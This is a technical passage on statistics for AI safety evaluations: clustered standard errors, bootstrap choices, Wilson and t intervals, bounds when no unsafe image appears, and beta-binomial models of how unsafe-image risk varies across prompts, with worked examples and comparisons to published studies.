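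With K images for every prompt, this gives nearly the same result as the prompt averages. The K deviations for prompt i add up to K(a_i − m), where m is the estimated unsafe rate. Multiplying every deviation by every other one, and by itself, therefore gives K²(a_i − m)². Adding this over prompts and dividing by (PK)² gives

clustered variance = (sum of (a_i − m)²) / P²

The prompt-average method divides the same sum by P(P − 1), so the clustered standard error is √((P − 1)/P) times the prompt-average one. With 8 prompts it is 12.5 points instead of 13.3, but with 256 prompts the difference is only 0.2%.

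Miller calculated both kinds of standard error for Anthropic's models on three tests. DROP and RACE-H include several questions about each passage, and MGSM contains the same mathematics problems in several languages.

| Test | Questions | Clusters | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
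| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

The ratio is the square root of the design effect, so it depends on cluster size as well as ρ. MGSM has ten questions per cluster, and its ratio implies a ρ of about 0.28. RACE-H has about three questions per passage, so its ratio cannot be large. DROP has about 16 questions per passage, which matches the number of seeds per prompt in the 256-prompt test. Its ratio of 3.05 is close to the 2.89 calculated for that test with the fitted ρ. But the clusters in Miller's table are groups of different questions, so the ratios show how large the correction can be but don't measure how much repeated images agree.

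### Four ways to resample the table

The bootstrap estimates a standard error by simulation. It treats the observed table as if it were the population, draws new tables from it, and records how much the rate varies. For new prompts, the steps are:

1. Draw P prompts at random from the P in the test, with replacement, so that some come up several times and others not at all.
2. Keep all K verdicts of each drawn prompt, and count a prompt twice if it came up twice.
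3. Calculate the unsafe rate of this new table.
4. Repeat the first three steps several thousand times.

The standard deviation of the recorded rates is the bootstrap standard error. The range between their 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles is a 95% interval, called the percentile interval.

One draw in the 8 × 5 example might pick prompts 2, 8, 5, 8, 1, 7, 3 and 6. Prompt 8, which failed every time, counts twice, so the new table has 14 unsafe images out of 40, or 35%. Another draw might miss prompt 8 and give a much lower rate.

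A tester could instead resample single images from the whole table, or resample seeds while keeping every prompt. A two-stage bootstrap draws prompts and then, for each drawn prompt, draws K of its verdicts with replacement. Each version reproduces a different variance, and for an average the result of endless resampling has an exact formula:

| What the bootstrap resamples | Variance of the resampled rate | Standard error, 8 × 5 example |
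|---|---|---|
| Single images | m(1 − m)/(PK) | 6.6 points |
| Whole prompts | (sum of (a_i − m)²)/P² | 12.5 points |
| Seeds within fixed prompts | (average of a_i(1 − a_i))/(PK) | 3.5 points |
| Prompts, then seeds within them | Sum of the variances for whole prompts and for seeds | 13.0 points |

Resampling single images reproduces the binomial standard error, because it mixes verdicts from different prompts and so loses the grouping that makes the binomial formula wrong. Bootstrap intervals computed this way therefore have the same problem as binomial intervals.

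Resampling whole prompts gives the clustered standard error exactly, and so the variance for new prompts apart from the factor (P − 1)/P.

Resampling seeds within fixed prompts estimates the variance for the same prompts with fresh seeds. With K seeds per prompt, the estimate is too small by a factor of (K − 1)/K, because a prompt's observed verdicts differ less from their own average than from the prompt's true unsafe probability. With two seeds per prompt, the estimate is half what it should be. Multiplying the standard error by √(K/(K − 1)) corrects this, and raises it from 3.5 to 4.0 points in the example.

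For a plain average, the bootstrap therefore provides nothing beyond what the formulas give. Miller considers it unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the quantity of interest is complicated. It is useful for summaries without a simple formula, such as the share of all unsafe images that comes from the worst tenth of the prompts. If the test has a fixed number of prompts per harm category, the tester can draw prompts separately within each category. All four versions also assume that different prompts have independent seeds, which may be false when every prompt uses the same K seeds.

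### Why the two-stage bootstrap is too wide

Resampling whole prompts already reproduces seed noise along with the real differences between prompts, since both affect the prompt averages. The two-stage version adds the seed noise a second time by drawing seeds again within each resampled prompt, even though it looks like the most faithful copy of the experiment, in which the tester first chose prompts and then drew seeds for each.

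With many prompts, the variance from the two-stage bootstrap is on average

μ(1 − μ)[ρ/P + (2 − 1/K)(1 − ρ)/(PK)]

The correct variance has 1 in place of 2 − 1/K. The second helping of seed noise is not quite a full one, because resampling K verdicts understates their variance by the factor (K − 1)/K. In the 8 × 5 example, the extra noise happens to make up for most of the factor (P − 1)/P, which is why 13.0 points is close to the correct 13.3. With more prompts that factor is almost 1, and the interval comes out too wide by the following amounts:

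| Seeds per prompt | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 29% | 22% | 8% | 3% |
| 5 | 34% | 23% | 6% | 2% |
| 16 | 39% | 16% | 3% | 1% |

The error is small when prompts differ a lot, as they do in the 256-prompt test, and large when most of the variance comes from seeds. It makes the tester too cautious, which is usually less harmful than an interval half as wide as it should be. Leaving out the second stage avoids the error.

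Either method can look good in a simulation, depending on the ρ assumed. Indeed's *Bootstrap confidence intervals for LLM evaluation* (2026) compares bootstrap strategies for a language model that sorts inputs into four classes, with several runs per input. It simulates 2,000 tests for each set-up and draws 5,000 bootstrap samples from each test. The model is right 70% of the time overall, and between 62% and 77% depending on the true class. If repeated runs are independent once the class is known, ρ is only about 0.025.

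With five runs per input and that ρ, resampling single answers would give an interval 5% too narrow, and two-stage resampling would give one 31% too wide. With the ρ of 0.49 fitted to the image test, resampling single images would make the interval 42% too narrow, and two-stage resampling would make it 7% too wide. Which bootstrap is more accurate therefore depends on ρ, so a simulation used to choose one should have a ρ similar to that of the planned test.

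### Intervals from few prompts

An interval of ±1.96 standard errors assumes that the estimated rate is normally distributed and that the standard error is known. With few prompts, the standard error is itself a rough estimate. The usual remedy is to replace 1.96 with a quantile of Student's t distribution with P − 1 degrees of freedom. This multiplier is 2.36 for 8 prompts, 2.09 for 20, 2.05 for 30 and 1.97 for 256. It does not depend on the number of images, so it is still 2.36 for 8 prompts with 500 seeds each.

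In the 8 × 5 example, the t interval is 22.5% ± 31.5 points, or −9.0% to 54.0%. An unsafe rate cannot be negative, so the tester can cut the interval off at 0 without changing its coverage. A negative limit is still a warning that the estimate's distribution is skewed, so a symmetric interval is likely to reach too far down and not far enough up.

A t interval on the log-odds scale avoids the impossible values. The tester converts the rate m to log-odds, ln(m/(1 − m)), divides the standard error by m(1 − m), applies the t multiplier, and converts both limits back into rates. In the example, this gives 4.5% to 63.9%. The percentile interval from resampling whole prompts runs from about 2.5% to 50%. It also stays above 0, but it doesn't allow for the imprecision of the standard error.

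The t multiplier does not help when a test has few prompts and none of them fails. Suppose 5% of prompts always fail and the rest never do. A test with 20 prompts will contain no failing prompt 36% of the time. Every prompt average is then 0, so the standard error is 0 and the interval is the single point 0%. Across all such 20-prompt tests, a 95% t interval contains the true failure rate of 5% only 64% of the time.

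In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) measured how often such failures happen. Under the central limit theorem (CLT), averages of many independent values are approximately normal, which justifies intervals of ±1.96 standard errors. The researchers drew 100 true success rates between 0 and 1 and simulated 200 tests for each rate at each of four sizes: 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. They then measured each method's coverage.

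With independent questions, the 95% normal interval covered the true rate 92.5% of the time at 100 questions, and less often in smaller tests. The bootstrap interval's coverage was also too low. The Wilson interval did well, as did a Bayesian interval that starts by treating all rates as equally likely. On a real tool-use test with 20 questions, some normal intervals extended below 0% or above 100%, and others had zero width.

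A further simulation grouped questions into clusters, each with its own success probability. The spread of these probabilities around the overall rate differed between tests. Half of the simulated tests had a ρ above 0.59, calculated for clusters of questions instead of prompts, so the clustering was about as strong as in the 256-prompt test. Both the ordinary and the clustered normal intervals had too little coverage in small tests. Only a Bayesian interval from a model that included the clusters had the right coverage at every test size.

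The Bayesian method did well partly because the simulated data came from the same model it assumes, with the same distribution for how much clusters differ. In additional simulations, Bowyer and colleagues changed the distribution of the overall rate, and also fixed that rate at 50%, 80% or 95%, and the method still did well. But they kept the same distribution for how much clusters differ, and real prompts may not follow it.

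The bootstrap result is harder to apply to images. Bowyer and colleagues say only that their bootstrap resamples the original data with replacement, so it is unclear whether they drew single questions or whole clusters in the clustered simulation. Drawing single questions would have failed for the reasons above. With few clusters, drawing whole clusters would also have made the intervals too narrow, because of the factor (P − 1)/P and the lack of a t multiplier.

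*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from simulations with one score per item. Bootstrap intervals were too narrow in nearly all conditions, and the paper strongly advises against using them with fewer than 100 items. It recommends the Wilson interval for yes/no scores. For scores on a scale from 0 to 1, it recommends a t interval on the log-odds scale, which maintained its coverage from 10 to 100 items.

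That second recommendation is useful for image tests because a prompt average is a score between 0 and 1. One of Arawjo's simulated score distributions had 70% zeros, with the rest spread over low and middling values. The 256-prompt test was fairly similar, with 57% of its averages at 0. The simulations support using the recommendation here only indirectly, because they did not start from repeated verdicts.

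When an interval is meant to cover new prompts, the number of items in all these simulations corresponds to the number of prompts, not images. The full title of the paper by Bowyer and colleagues warns against normal intervals with "fewer than a few hundred datapoints". A test with 256 prompts and 4,096 images therefore only just meets that standard.

### What evalci and evalstats compute

Two Python packages from 2026 calculate intervals for language-model tests with repeated runs. Both would accept a table of image verdicts, with prompts as items and seeds as runs.

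The *evalci* package (Chandrahas, 2026) has separate functions for independent and clustered scores. `cluster_ci` takes a list of scores and a list of cluster labels and resamples whole clusters. With the prompt as the label, it gives the interval for new prompts. `ci` offers Wilson and exact binomial intervals, which assume independent scores. The documentation shows both functions, but a tester who passes all 4,096 verdicts to `ci` gets the misleading binomial interval with no sign that anything is wrong.

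Chandrahas checked the package's bootstrap intervals on 200 simulated tests. With 200 tests, the measured coverage of a correct 95% method has a standard error of 1.5 percentage points, so the check would reveal a large error but could easily miss a true coverage of 92%. The paper lists no separate check for clustered data. It also attributes Miller's threefold difference between standard errors to sampling the same item repeatedly, but that figure comes from different questions about the same passage.

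The package *evalstats* uses the two-stage bootstrap when a test has three or more runs per input. Its documentation says this carries the variation between runs into the intervals, but resampling whole inputs already does so. The intervals in version 0.2.0 are therefore somewhat too wide, apart from the effect of having few inputs. The documentation also describes 99% intervals, which are about 31% wider than 95% intervals from the same data, so a tester should check the level before comparing results.

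The double counting matters less when ρ is high. Arawjo, who wrote the package, ran six language models on nine benchmarks, five times each, and found a median ρ of about 0.75. With that ρ and five runs, the two-stage interval is about 2% too wide. For an image test with a ρ of 0.1 and five seeds, it would be 23% too wide.

Arawjo's paper, which appeared after that version, describes a newer design with 95% intervals by default and special methods for repeated runs, including an adapted Wilson interval. It leaves validating those methods to future work. It also reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items, a cutoff that would exclude the 8 × 5 example.

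A tester can avoid both problems by averaging each prompt's scores across seeds and passing one number per prompt. The package then receives an ordinary single-run test with P scores between 0 and 1, a case for which Arawjo validated the intervals. With *evalci*, bootstrapping the P averages is the same as resampling whole prompts.

### Low unsafe rates

Well-defended image models may produce unsafe images 1% of the time or less. Most prompt averages are then 0, so the standard error depends on the few prompts that produced any unsafe images.

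In a hypothetical test with 100 prompts and 10 seeds each, 96 prompts give only safe images, and the other four give 1, 1, 2 and 6 unsafe ones. The unsafe rate is 1.0% and the standard error from the prompt averages is 0.64 points, so the t interval runs from −0.3% to 2.3%. The prompt with six unsafe images accounts for most of the variance. Without it, the rate would be 0.4% and the interval would end at 0.9%. A tester whose sample happens to miss such prompts gets both a low rate and a narrow interval.

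The Wilson interval handles low rates better. It contains every rate that is compatible with the estimate when the standard error is calculated from that rate, instead of from the estimate. A true rate of 3% has a larger standard error than a true rate of 1%, so the interval extends further upwards than downwards. With n independent images and z = 1.96, its centre and half-width are

centre = (m + z²/(2n)) / (1 + z²/n)

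half-width = z/(1 + z²/n) × √( m(1 − m)/n + z²/(4n²) )

For clustered images, n becomes the effective sample size. The tester can get it from the standard error of the prompt averages, without estimating ρ separately:

effective sample size = m(1 − m) / (standard error)²

In the example with 100 prompts, the effective sample size is 0.0099/0.0064², or about 239 images instead of 1,000. The Wilson interval is then 0.3% to 3.2%. Treating all 1,000 images as independent trials would give 0.5% to 1.8%.

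With few prompts, the t quantile should replace 1.96 here too. An adjustment for the number of clusters was part of what gave Anglin's simulated Wilson intervals close to 95% coverage. The methods differ most in a test as small as the 8 × 5 example:

| Method | 95% interval for new prompts |
|---|---|
| Binomial, all 40 images | 9.6% to 35.4% |
| Prompt averages, t | −9.0% to 54.0% |
| Whole-prompt bootstrap, percentiles | 2.5% to 50% |
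| Prompt averages, t on the log-odds scale | 4.5% to 63.9% |
| Wilson on the effective sample size, t | 5.4% to 59.6% |

The last two agree well, and either is a reasonable choice for a small test. The choice hardly matters for the 256-prompt test, which has an effective sample size of 490. Its Wilson interval is 12.6% to 19.1%, and its normal interval is 12.4% to 18.8%.

### When no image is unsafe

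If all 4,096 images in a test with 256 prompts and 16 seeds are safe, every prompt average is 0, and neither the averages nor the bootstrap gives a usable interval. The upper limit on the unsafe rate is 0.07% if the images are independent and 1.2% if ρ is 1, but ρ can't be estimated from results with no unsafe images.

Counting prompts as trials gives a valid limit for new prompts. Let q be the chance that a new prompt gives at least one unsafe image in K seeds. For prompt i, that chance is 1 − (1 − p_i)^K. It cannot be smaller than p_i, because an unsafe image from the first seed is already enough. Averaging over prompts gives

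μ ≤ q

So the unsafe rate cannot exceed the share of prompts that give at least one unsafe image. Since different prompts are independent, the chance that all P prompts stay clean is exactly (1 − q)^P. Setting this to 5% gives the upper limit:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/P)

For 256 prompts, the limit is 1.16%. If the true μ were above this limit, q would be too, and a clean table would occur less than 5% of the time. The limit therefore has at least 95% coverage whatever the value of ρ.

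The limit of 0.07%, which counts images as trials, is valid for new prompts only if the verdicts are independent. Suppose 1.1% of prompts always produce unsafe images and the rest never do. The unsafe rate is then 1.1%, but 5.9% of tests with 256 prompts include none of the failing prompts and so find no unsafe images. Any method that reports a limit below 1.1% when a test finds no unsafe images is wrong in all of those tests, which is more than the allowed 5%. So without some assumption about ρ, no method can give a limit noticeably below 1.2% after such a test.

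More seeds per prompt do not lower this limit, although they make a clean result harder to achieve. A clean test of 256 prompts with one seed each also gives 1.2%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate for new prompts is below 0.1%, a tester needs about 3,000 prompts with no unsafe images.

For a fixed list of prompts, the lower limit of 0.07% is valid. The chance that every image is safe is the product of the (1 − p_i)^K. For a given average of the p_i, a product like this is largest when all the p_i are equal, so

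chance of a clean table ≤ (1 − μ)^(PK)

If the list's own unsafe rate were above 0.07%, the chance of a clean table would be below 5%. The tester has run every prompt on the list, so any prompt that always fails would have appeared in the results. A company that tests the same 256 prompts after every update can therefore report an upper limit of 0.07% on the unsafe rate for those prompts.

Counting prompts also works when a few images are unsafe. The tester scores each prompt 1 if any of its images was unsafe and 0 if none was, computes the exact binomial upper limit for q from these scores, and uses it as an upper limit for μ. If one prompt out of 256 scores 1, the limit rises to about 1.8%, whether that prompt gave one unsafe image or sixteen.

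The limit becomes loose as more prompts fail occasionally, because q can then be much larger than μ. In the example with 100 prompts and an unsafe rate of 1.0%, four prompts gave at least one unsafe image, and the limit is 8.9%. The Wilson interval's upper end was 3.2%, but its coverage is approximate, and the approximation is rough with only four such prompts.

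## Modelling the spread of risk across prompts with the beta-binomial

An interval for the unsafe rate depends only on the mean and variance of the per-prompt unsafe probabilities. Other results, such as how many of the prompts that gave no unsafe image with 16 seeds would give one with 100, depend on the whole distribution. The beta-binomial model allows such predictions by assuming that the probabilities follow a beta distribution.

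### The model

The beta-binomial model draws each prompt's unsafe probability p_i from a beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1 and has two positive parameters, α and β. Given p_i, the number of unsafe images among the prompt's K seeds is binomial. The height of the beta curve at p is proportional to p^(α−1) × (1 − p)^(β−1). The curve has a single hump when both parameters are above 1 and is U-shaped when both are below 1, with most prompts' unsafe probabilities near 0 or 1.

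The mean of the curve is the unsafe rate, and its variance is μ(1 − μ)/(α + β + 1). Dividing that variance by μ(1 − μ) gives ρ:

μ = α/(α + β)

ρ = 1/(α + β + 1)

Bowyer and colleagues parameterise the same model by its mean and its concentration, α + β. A high concentration means that prompts have similar unsafe probabilities, so ρ is low.

The beta curve describes how risk varies across prompts, not how uncertain a tester is about one prompt. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) makes this distinction for AI agents that attempt each task several times. The parameters α and β, like ρ, are specific to one combination of prompt list, model and classifier.

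The probability of each count follows from a simple rule. If k images from a prompt include c unsafe ones, the next image is unsafe with probability (α + c)/(α + β + k). Multiplying these probabilities over all K images, and counting the orders in which c unsafe images can occur, gives

P(c) = C(K, c) × [α(α + 1)…(α + c − 1)] × [β(β + 1)…(β + K − c − 1)] / [(α + β)(α + β + 1)…(α + β + K − 1)]

where C(K, c) is the number of ways to choose c images out of K. The first bracket is 1 if c is 0, and the second is 1 if c is K.

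Under this rule, a prompt's second image is unsafe with probability (α + 1)/(α + β + 1) if the first was unsafe, and α/(α + β + 1) if the first was safe. ρ is the difference between these two probabilities, 1/(α + β + 1).

### Fitting α and β

The method of moments calculates α and β from the mean m and the ρ estimated by the analysis of variance. The concentration is 1/ρ − 1, α is m times the concentration, and β is the concentration minus α. In the example with 8 prompts and 5 seeds, m is 0.225 and ρ is 0.67, which gives α = 0.11 and β = 0.37. The method fails if the estimated ρ is zero or negative, because no beta distribution has such a ρ.

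Maximum likelihood estimation instead uses the α and β that make the observed counts most probable. The likelihood is the product of P(c) over all prompts, and a standard optimiser can maximise its logarithm in well under a second. For the same 8 prompts, this gives α = 0.13, β = 0.42 and ρ = 0.65. If prompts have different numbers of images, K in each prompt's P(c) is the number of images for that prompt.

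Fitting a beta curve directly to the prompt averages tends to overstate ρ. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, call this the two-stage fit and warn that it treats the averages as free of noise. With K seeds per prompt, matching the mean and variance of the raw averages therefore gives, on average, ρ + (1 − ρ)/K instead of ρ. For five seeds and a true ρ of 0.49, the result is about 0.59.

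A second problem with the shortcut is that it can't handle prompts with an average of 0, which are common in most image tests. The likelihood of a beta curve includes the logarithm of every average, and the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) describes earlier work that sorted raw success rates into bins before fitting a beta curve. Binning avoids the infinite logarithms, but the binned rates still contain the noise. The beta-binomial likelihood uses the counts themselves and has neither problem.

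### The fit to the 256-prompt test

Without the count for each prompt, neither method works on the test by Friedrich and colleagues, but their published figures still fix the two parameters. The mean has to be 15.58%, and the share of prompts with no unsafe image in 16 seeds has to be 57%. The tester can try different concentrations, set α to 0.1558 times each one, and calculate how many prompts would have no unsafe image:

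| α + β | ρ | No unsafe image in 16 | All 16 unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 68% | 4.5% |
| 1.05 | 0.49 | 57% | 1.5% |
| 2 | 0.33 | 45% | 0.3% |
| Test result | | 57% | 2.3% |

A concentration of 1.05 matches the share of prompts with no unsafe image, with α = 0.16, β = 0.89 and ρ = 0.49. The fit did not use the last column, which counts prompts with only unsafe images, so that column can serve as a check. The model predicts 3.7 such prompts, and the test had 6. If the model were right, 6 or more would occur about 18% of the time, so the difference is not evidence against it. Matching the last column instead would give a ρ of about 0.55.

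If risk across prompts follows a beta distribution, the estimate of ρ has a standard error of about 0.04. Without any assumption about the distribution's shape, the published figures are consistent with any ρ from 0.28 to 0.80, so most of the apparent precision comes from the beta assumption.

Both parameters are below 1, so the curve is U-shaped, but it is very lopsided. About 46% of prompts have an unsafe probability below 1%, and 60% have one below 5%. Only 2.4% are above 90%. The curve is lowest at 88% and rises slightly from there. Since β has a standard error of about 0.15, its true value could be above 1, in which case the curve would not rise at the right-hand end.

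Under the fitted curve, the risk is concentrated in a fairly small group of prompts, though few prompts always fail. About one prompt in eight has an unsafe probability above 50%, and these prompts produce roughly 59% of the unsafe images. The 60% of prompts with an unsafe probability below 5% produce less than 3% of them.

### Estimates for single prompts

The model can estimate a single prompt's unsafe probability from its own images together with the results for all the other prompts:

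estimated p_i = (c + α)/(K + α + β)

This is the same as adding α + β imaginary images with the average unsafe rate to the prompt's own results. It pulls every estimate towards the overall rate, an effect called shrinkage. *DIAG* (2026) uses the formula to score mathematics topics by how often they yield useful training examples, so that a topic with few attempts does not get an extreme score by luck.

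| Unsafe images | Raw average | Shrunken estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 2 | 0% | 5.4% |
| 2 of 2 | 100% | 71% |
| 0 of 16 | 0% | 1.0% |
| 1 of 16 | 6.3% | 6.8% |
| 8 of 16 | 50% | 48% |
| 16 of 16 | 100% | 95% |

Shrinkage changes little with 16 seeds because the concentration is worth only about one extra image. It matters much more with two seeds.

The model also narrows the range for a prompt with no unsafe images in 16 seeds. Under the fitted beta curve, there is a 95% chance that the prompt's unsafe rate is below about 5%, compared with an upper limit of 17% from its own images alone. The extra precision comes from the other prompts, many of which have unsafe rates close to 0, and is justified only if this prompt is of the same sort as the rest.

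The beta-binomial gives all prompts with the same failure count the same estimate, however different their wording. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, show that the wording also helps predict failures. They ran language models five times on each of 5,694 safety prompts, then trained a classifier on the prompt text to predict failures. For Qwen 2.5 7B, 16.0% of the prompts with no failure in five tries failed at least once in 150 separate tries. Among the tenth of these prompts that the classifier ranked as riskiest, 40.8% did. Image testers who can run more seeds could use such a ranking to choose which prompts with no observed failures to run again.

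### Predicting what more seeds would find

The chance that a new prompt gives at least one unsafe image in K tries is 1 − P(0). For the fitted model it grows slowly:

| Seeds | Beta-binomial fit | If every prompt had p = 15.58% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 5 | 32% | 57% |
| 16 | 43% | 93% |
| 100 | 58% | Almost 100% |
| 1,000 | 71% | Almost 100% |

The fit predicts that 42% of prompts would still have no unsafe image after 100 seeds. A calculation from the raw averages gives the 147 prompts with no unsafe image a probability of exactly 0 of producing one, so their share stays at 57% however many seeds the tester adds.

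Feng and colleagues derive a simple approximation for large K. The share of prompts without a failure shrinks in proportion to K^(−α), so α alone sets how fast new failures appear. With α = 0.164, ten times as many seeds leave about 69% of the clean prompts clean. A tester can start from the share actually observed, as in their best-performing estimator:

clean share after N seeds ≈ clean share after K seeds × (K/N)^α

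For the 256-prompt test, 57.4% × (16/100)^0.164 is 42.5%, almost the same as the full calculation.

Feng and colleagues tested this estimator on 159 harmful requests to language models, in twelve combinations of attack, model and judge. They drew 100 tries per request from a pool of 10,000, and predicted the share of requests with at least one success in 1,000 tries. The average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the raw averages. The largest error was 6 points. Nine of the twelve predictions were too low and two were too high, and they acknowledge that the estimator tends to underestimate.

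In their simulations with a budget of 10,000 tries, a true α of 0.4 and a true β of 4, about ten tries per request gave the most precise estimate of α, whereas a single try per request is best for estimating the overall rate.

Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, tested the method on 104 pairs of a language model and a benchmark, with 80 recorded tries per task. They used mixtures of up to four beta curves and chose the number with a statistical criterion. They used five tries to predict the chance that all of 60 tries succeed, and the chance of at least one success averaged over 1 to 60 tries. The table gives the mean error over both predictions, in percentage points.

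| Tasks | Tasks per benchmark | Raw averages | Beta mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics, older set | 30 | 12.90 | 4.84 |
| Competition mathematics, newer set | 30 to 53 | 14.77 | 6.55 |
| Graduate-level science | 3,600 | 13.65 | 1.42 |

The error is smallest on the benchmark with thousands of tasks, although the benchmarks also differ in their tasks and models. An image test with 256 prompts is much closer in size to the mathematics benchmarks, so errors of several points would not be surprising.

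The model is useful mainly for extrapolation. If the tester already has K seeds per prompt and wants the chance of at least one unsafe image in k tries, with k no larger than K, a direct calculation needs no beta curve. For each prompt, it takes the share of all possible sets of k images that contain an unsafe one:

1 − C(K − c, k)/C(K, k)

If one of a prompt's 16 images is unsafe, the estimated chance of getting at least one unsafe image in four tries is 25%. Averaging these estimates over prompts gives an unbiased estimate, which Tironi and colleagues found to be more accurate on average than the beta-binomial mixture for every number of tries it covers.

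The fit also gives intervals. On one mathematics competition with 30 tasks, all 60 intervals (20 models, three measures each) contained the result from 80 tries. This is weaker support than it seems, because the result from 80 tries uses the same 30 tasks, while the intervals, which were 25 to 30 points wide, also allow for the choice of tasks.

### Prompts that never fail

Under a beta distribution, no prompt has an unsafe probability of exactly 0, so the beta-binomial model predicts that every prompt will fail if it is run with enough seeds. With the fitted values, the share of prompts with no failures would fall to 10% only after about 690,000 seeds per prompt. But some prompts may be harmless for a given image model and would never fail, however many seeds were run.

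Statisticians handle such cases with zero-inflated models. In the zero-inflated binomial, as *Asymptotic properties in the Probit-Zero-inflated Binomial regression model* (2021) defines it, some units always have a count of zero, and the rest have ordinary binomial counts. The simplest version for images assumes that some prompts never produce an unsafe image and that all the others have the same probability of producing one. To match the 256-prompt test, 57% of the prompts would have to be harmless, and the rest would need an unsafe probability of 36%. This version is wrong because it predicts that practically no prompt would produce unsafe images all 16 times, and six did.

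Feng and colleagues suggest a more flexible version, in which a fixed share of prompts never fails and the rest follow a beta curve. Several such models match both the mean and the 57% of clean prompts:

| Share that never fails | Clean after 16 seeds | Clean after 100 | Clean after 1,000 | Prompts always unsafe in 16, of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 57% | 42% | 29% | 3.7 |
| 30% | 57% | 45% | 38% | 2.6 |
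| 50% | 57% | 52% | 50% | 0.8 |

The models look identical in the clean prompts at 16 seeds but differ greatly at 1,000. The model in the last row predicts that fewer than one prompt will always fail, but six did. This counts against the model only if a single beta curve fits all the prompts that can fail. Adding a separate group of nearly always unsafe prompts to the model would remove the conflict.

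Tironi and colleagues point out that counts from m tries depend on the distribution of probabilities only through its first m moments, meaning the averages of p, p², and so on up to p^m. Two distributions with the same first 16 moments would give the same distribution of failure counts at 16 seeds, even if only one of them included prompts that never fail. With one seed per prompt, the counts depend only on the mean. *Analysis of zero inflated dichotomous variables from a Bayesian perspective* (2021) deals with that case by assuming that at most half the units can have the outcome and that those units have it at least half the time, so the separation between units that can have the outcome and units that cannot comes from the assumption. Neither part of this assumption is plausible for image prompts, many of which fail rarely.

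Testing the clean prompts with more seeds would give evidence about how many prompts are harmless. Suppose a tester ran the 147 clean prompts with 84 new seeds each, or 12,348 images in all. The models predict that about 38 of these prompts would give an unsafe image if no prompts are harmless, 30 if 30% of all prompts are harmless, and 14 if half are. These counts would vary by about 4 or 5 by chance, so the test could distinguish 0% from 50% but not 0% from 30%. With 984 new seeds each, the predicted counts would be 72, 50 and 17, but the test would need about 145,000 images. Even then, a prompt that gives an unsafe image once in a million images would look harmless, though for most purposes the difference doesn't matter.

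Someone would also have to look at the flagged images. If false alarms occurred at random in 1% of images, roughly the noise level of the classifier in the 256-prompt test, 63% of harmless prompts would get at least one unsafe label in 100 seeds. The classifier can also create zeros by missing unsafe images. As *Zero-Inflated Logistic Regression Models with Shared Design* (2026) notes, positive outcomes that are systematically recorded as zeros have the same effect as a group that never has the outcome. For example, a classifier that cannot recognise a particular hate symbol would make every prompt for that symbol look harmless.

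The data of Broadwater and Broadwater allow a test of the plain beta-binomial on language models. Fitting it to the five-try results and predicting how many of the 5,694 prompts would fail at least once in 150 tries gives:

| Model | Failure rate | Failed in 5 tries | Predicted for 150 | Observed in 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.5% | 771 | About 1,460 | 1,554 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 0.63% | 84 | About 210 | 290 |

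The predictions are too low, like most of those by Feng and colleagues. A large group of prompts that never fail would have made them too high. Errors by the judge may explain the low predictions, because it agreed with a human rater on only 80% of a sample of 200 answers, and even rare false alarms add up over 150 tries. For these models, there is no sign that the plain beta-binomial overstates how many prompts can fail. Image prompts could differ, because some may describe scenes that the classifier would never flag.

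### Spreads with two humps

A beta curve can rise at both ends, but it cannot have two separate humps, though a list that mixes mild and harsh prompts may well have two. Suppose half the prompts have an unsafe probability of 2% and the other half 60%. The mean is 31% and ρ is 0.39. A beta-binomial with that mean and ρ gives the right standard error for the unsafe rate. But it predicts that 24% of prompts would produce no unsafe images in 16 seeds and 2.4% would produce one on every seed, when the true figures are 36% and almost zero.

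A mixture of two beta curves can describe this spread. Each additional curve adds three parameters: its own α and β and its share of the prompts. Tironi and colleagues choose the number of curves with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalises each parameter by the logarithm of the number of prompts. For 256 prompts, a second curve must raise the log-likelihood by more than 8.3 to be included. Fitting two curves also requires at least five seeds per prompt, because the mixture has five parameters and only K moments can be estimated from K seeds.

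The criterion chose a single curve in 95% of the fits, but most of those benchmarks had only 30 to 53 tasks, too few to show a second hump clearly. On the science benchmark with 3,600 tasks, it chose a single curve in only 43% of fits, and with 35 or more tries per task it chose at least two curves in 75%. A small test can therefore often support only a single beta curve, even if the true shape is more complex.

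A more detailed model does not guarantee good intervals. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* estimated a language model's error rates as a judge without human labels, using one beta-binomial for correct items and another for incorrect ones. On one benchmark, its intervals were about twelve times as wide as those of a binomial version. On a harder benchmark, they still contained the true rate of wrongly accepted items in only 57% of settings.

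### Checking the fit

The most direct check compares the number of prompts at each count from 0 to K with the number that the model predicts. For the 256-prompt test, the fitted model predicts:

| Unsafe images out of 16 | Predicted prompts | Observed prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 146 | 147 |
| 1 to 3 | 48 | Not reported |
| 4 to 8 | 31 | Not reported |
| 9 to 12 | 16 | Not reported |
| 13 to 15 | 11 | Not reported |
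| 16 | 4 | 6 |

The model predicts 106 prompts in the four middle rows combined, close to the 103 observed, but how those 103 are distributed would be a better test of the fit. For example, a hump around 5 or 6 unsafe images would count against a single beta curve. A chi-squared test can combine the rows into one p-value, after merging rows with very few expected prompts.

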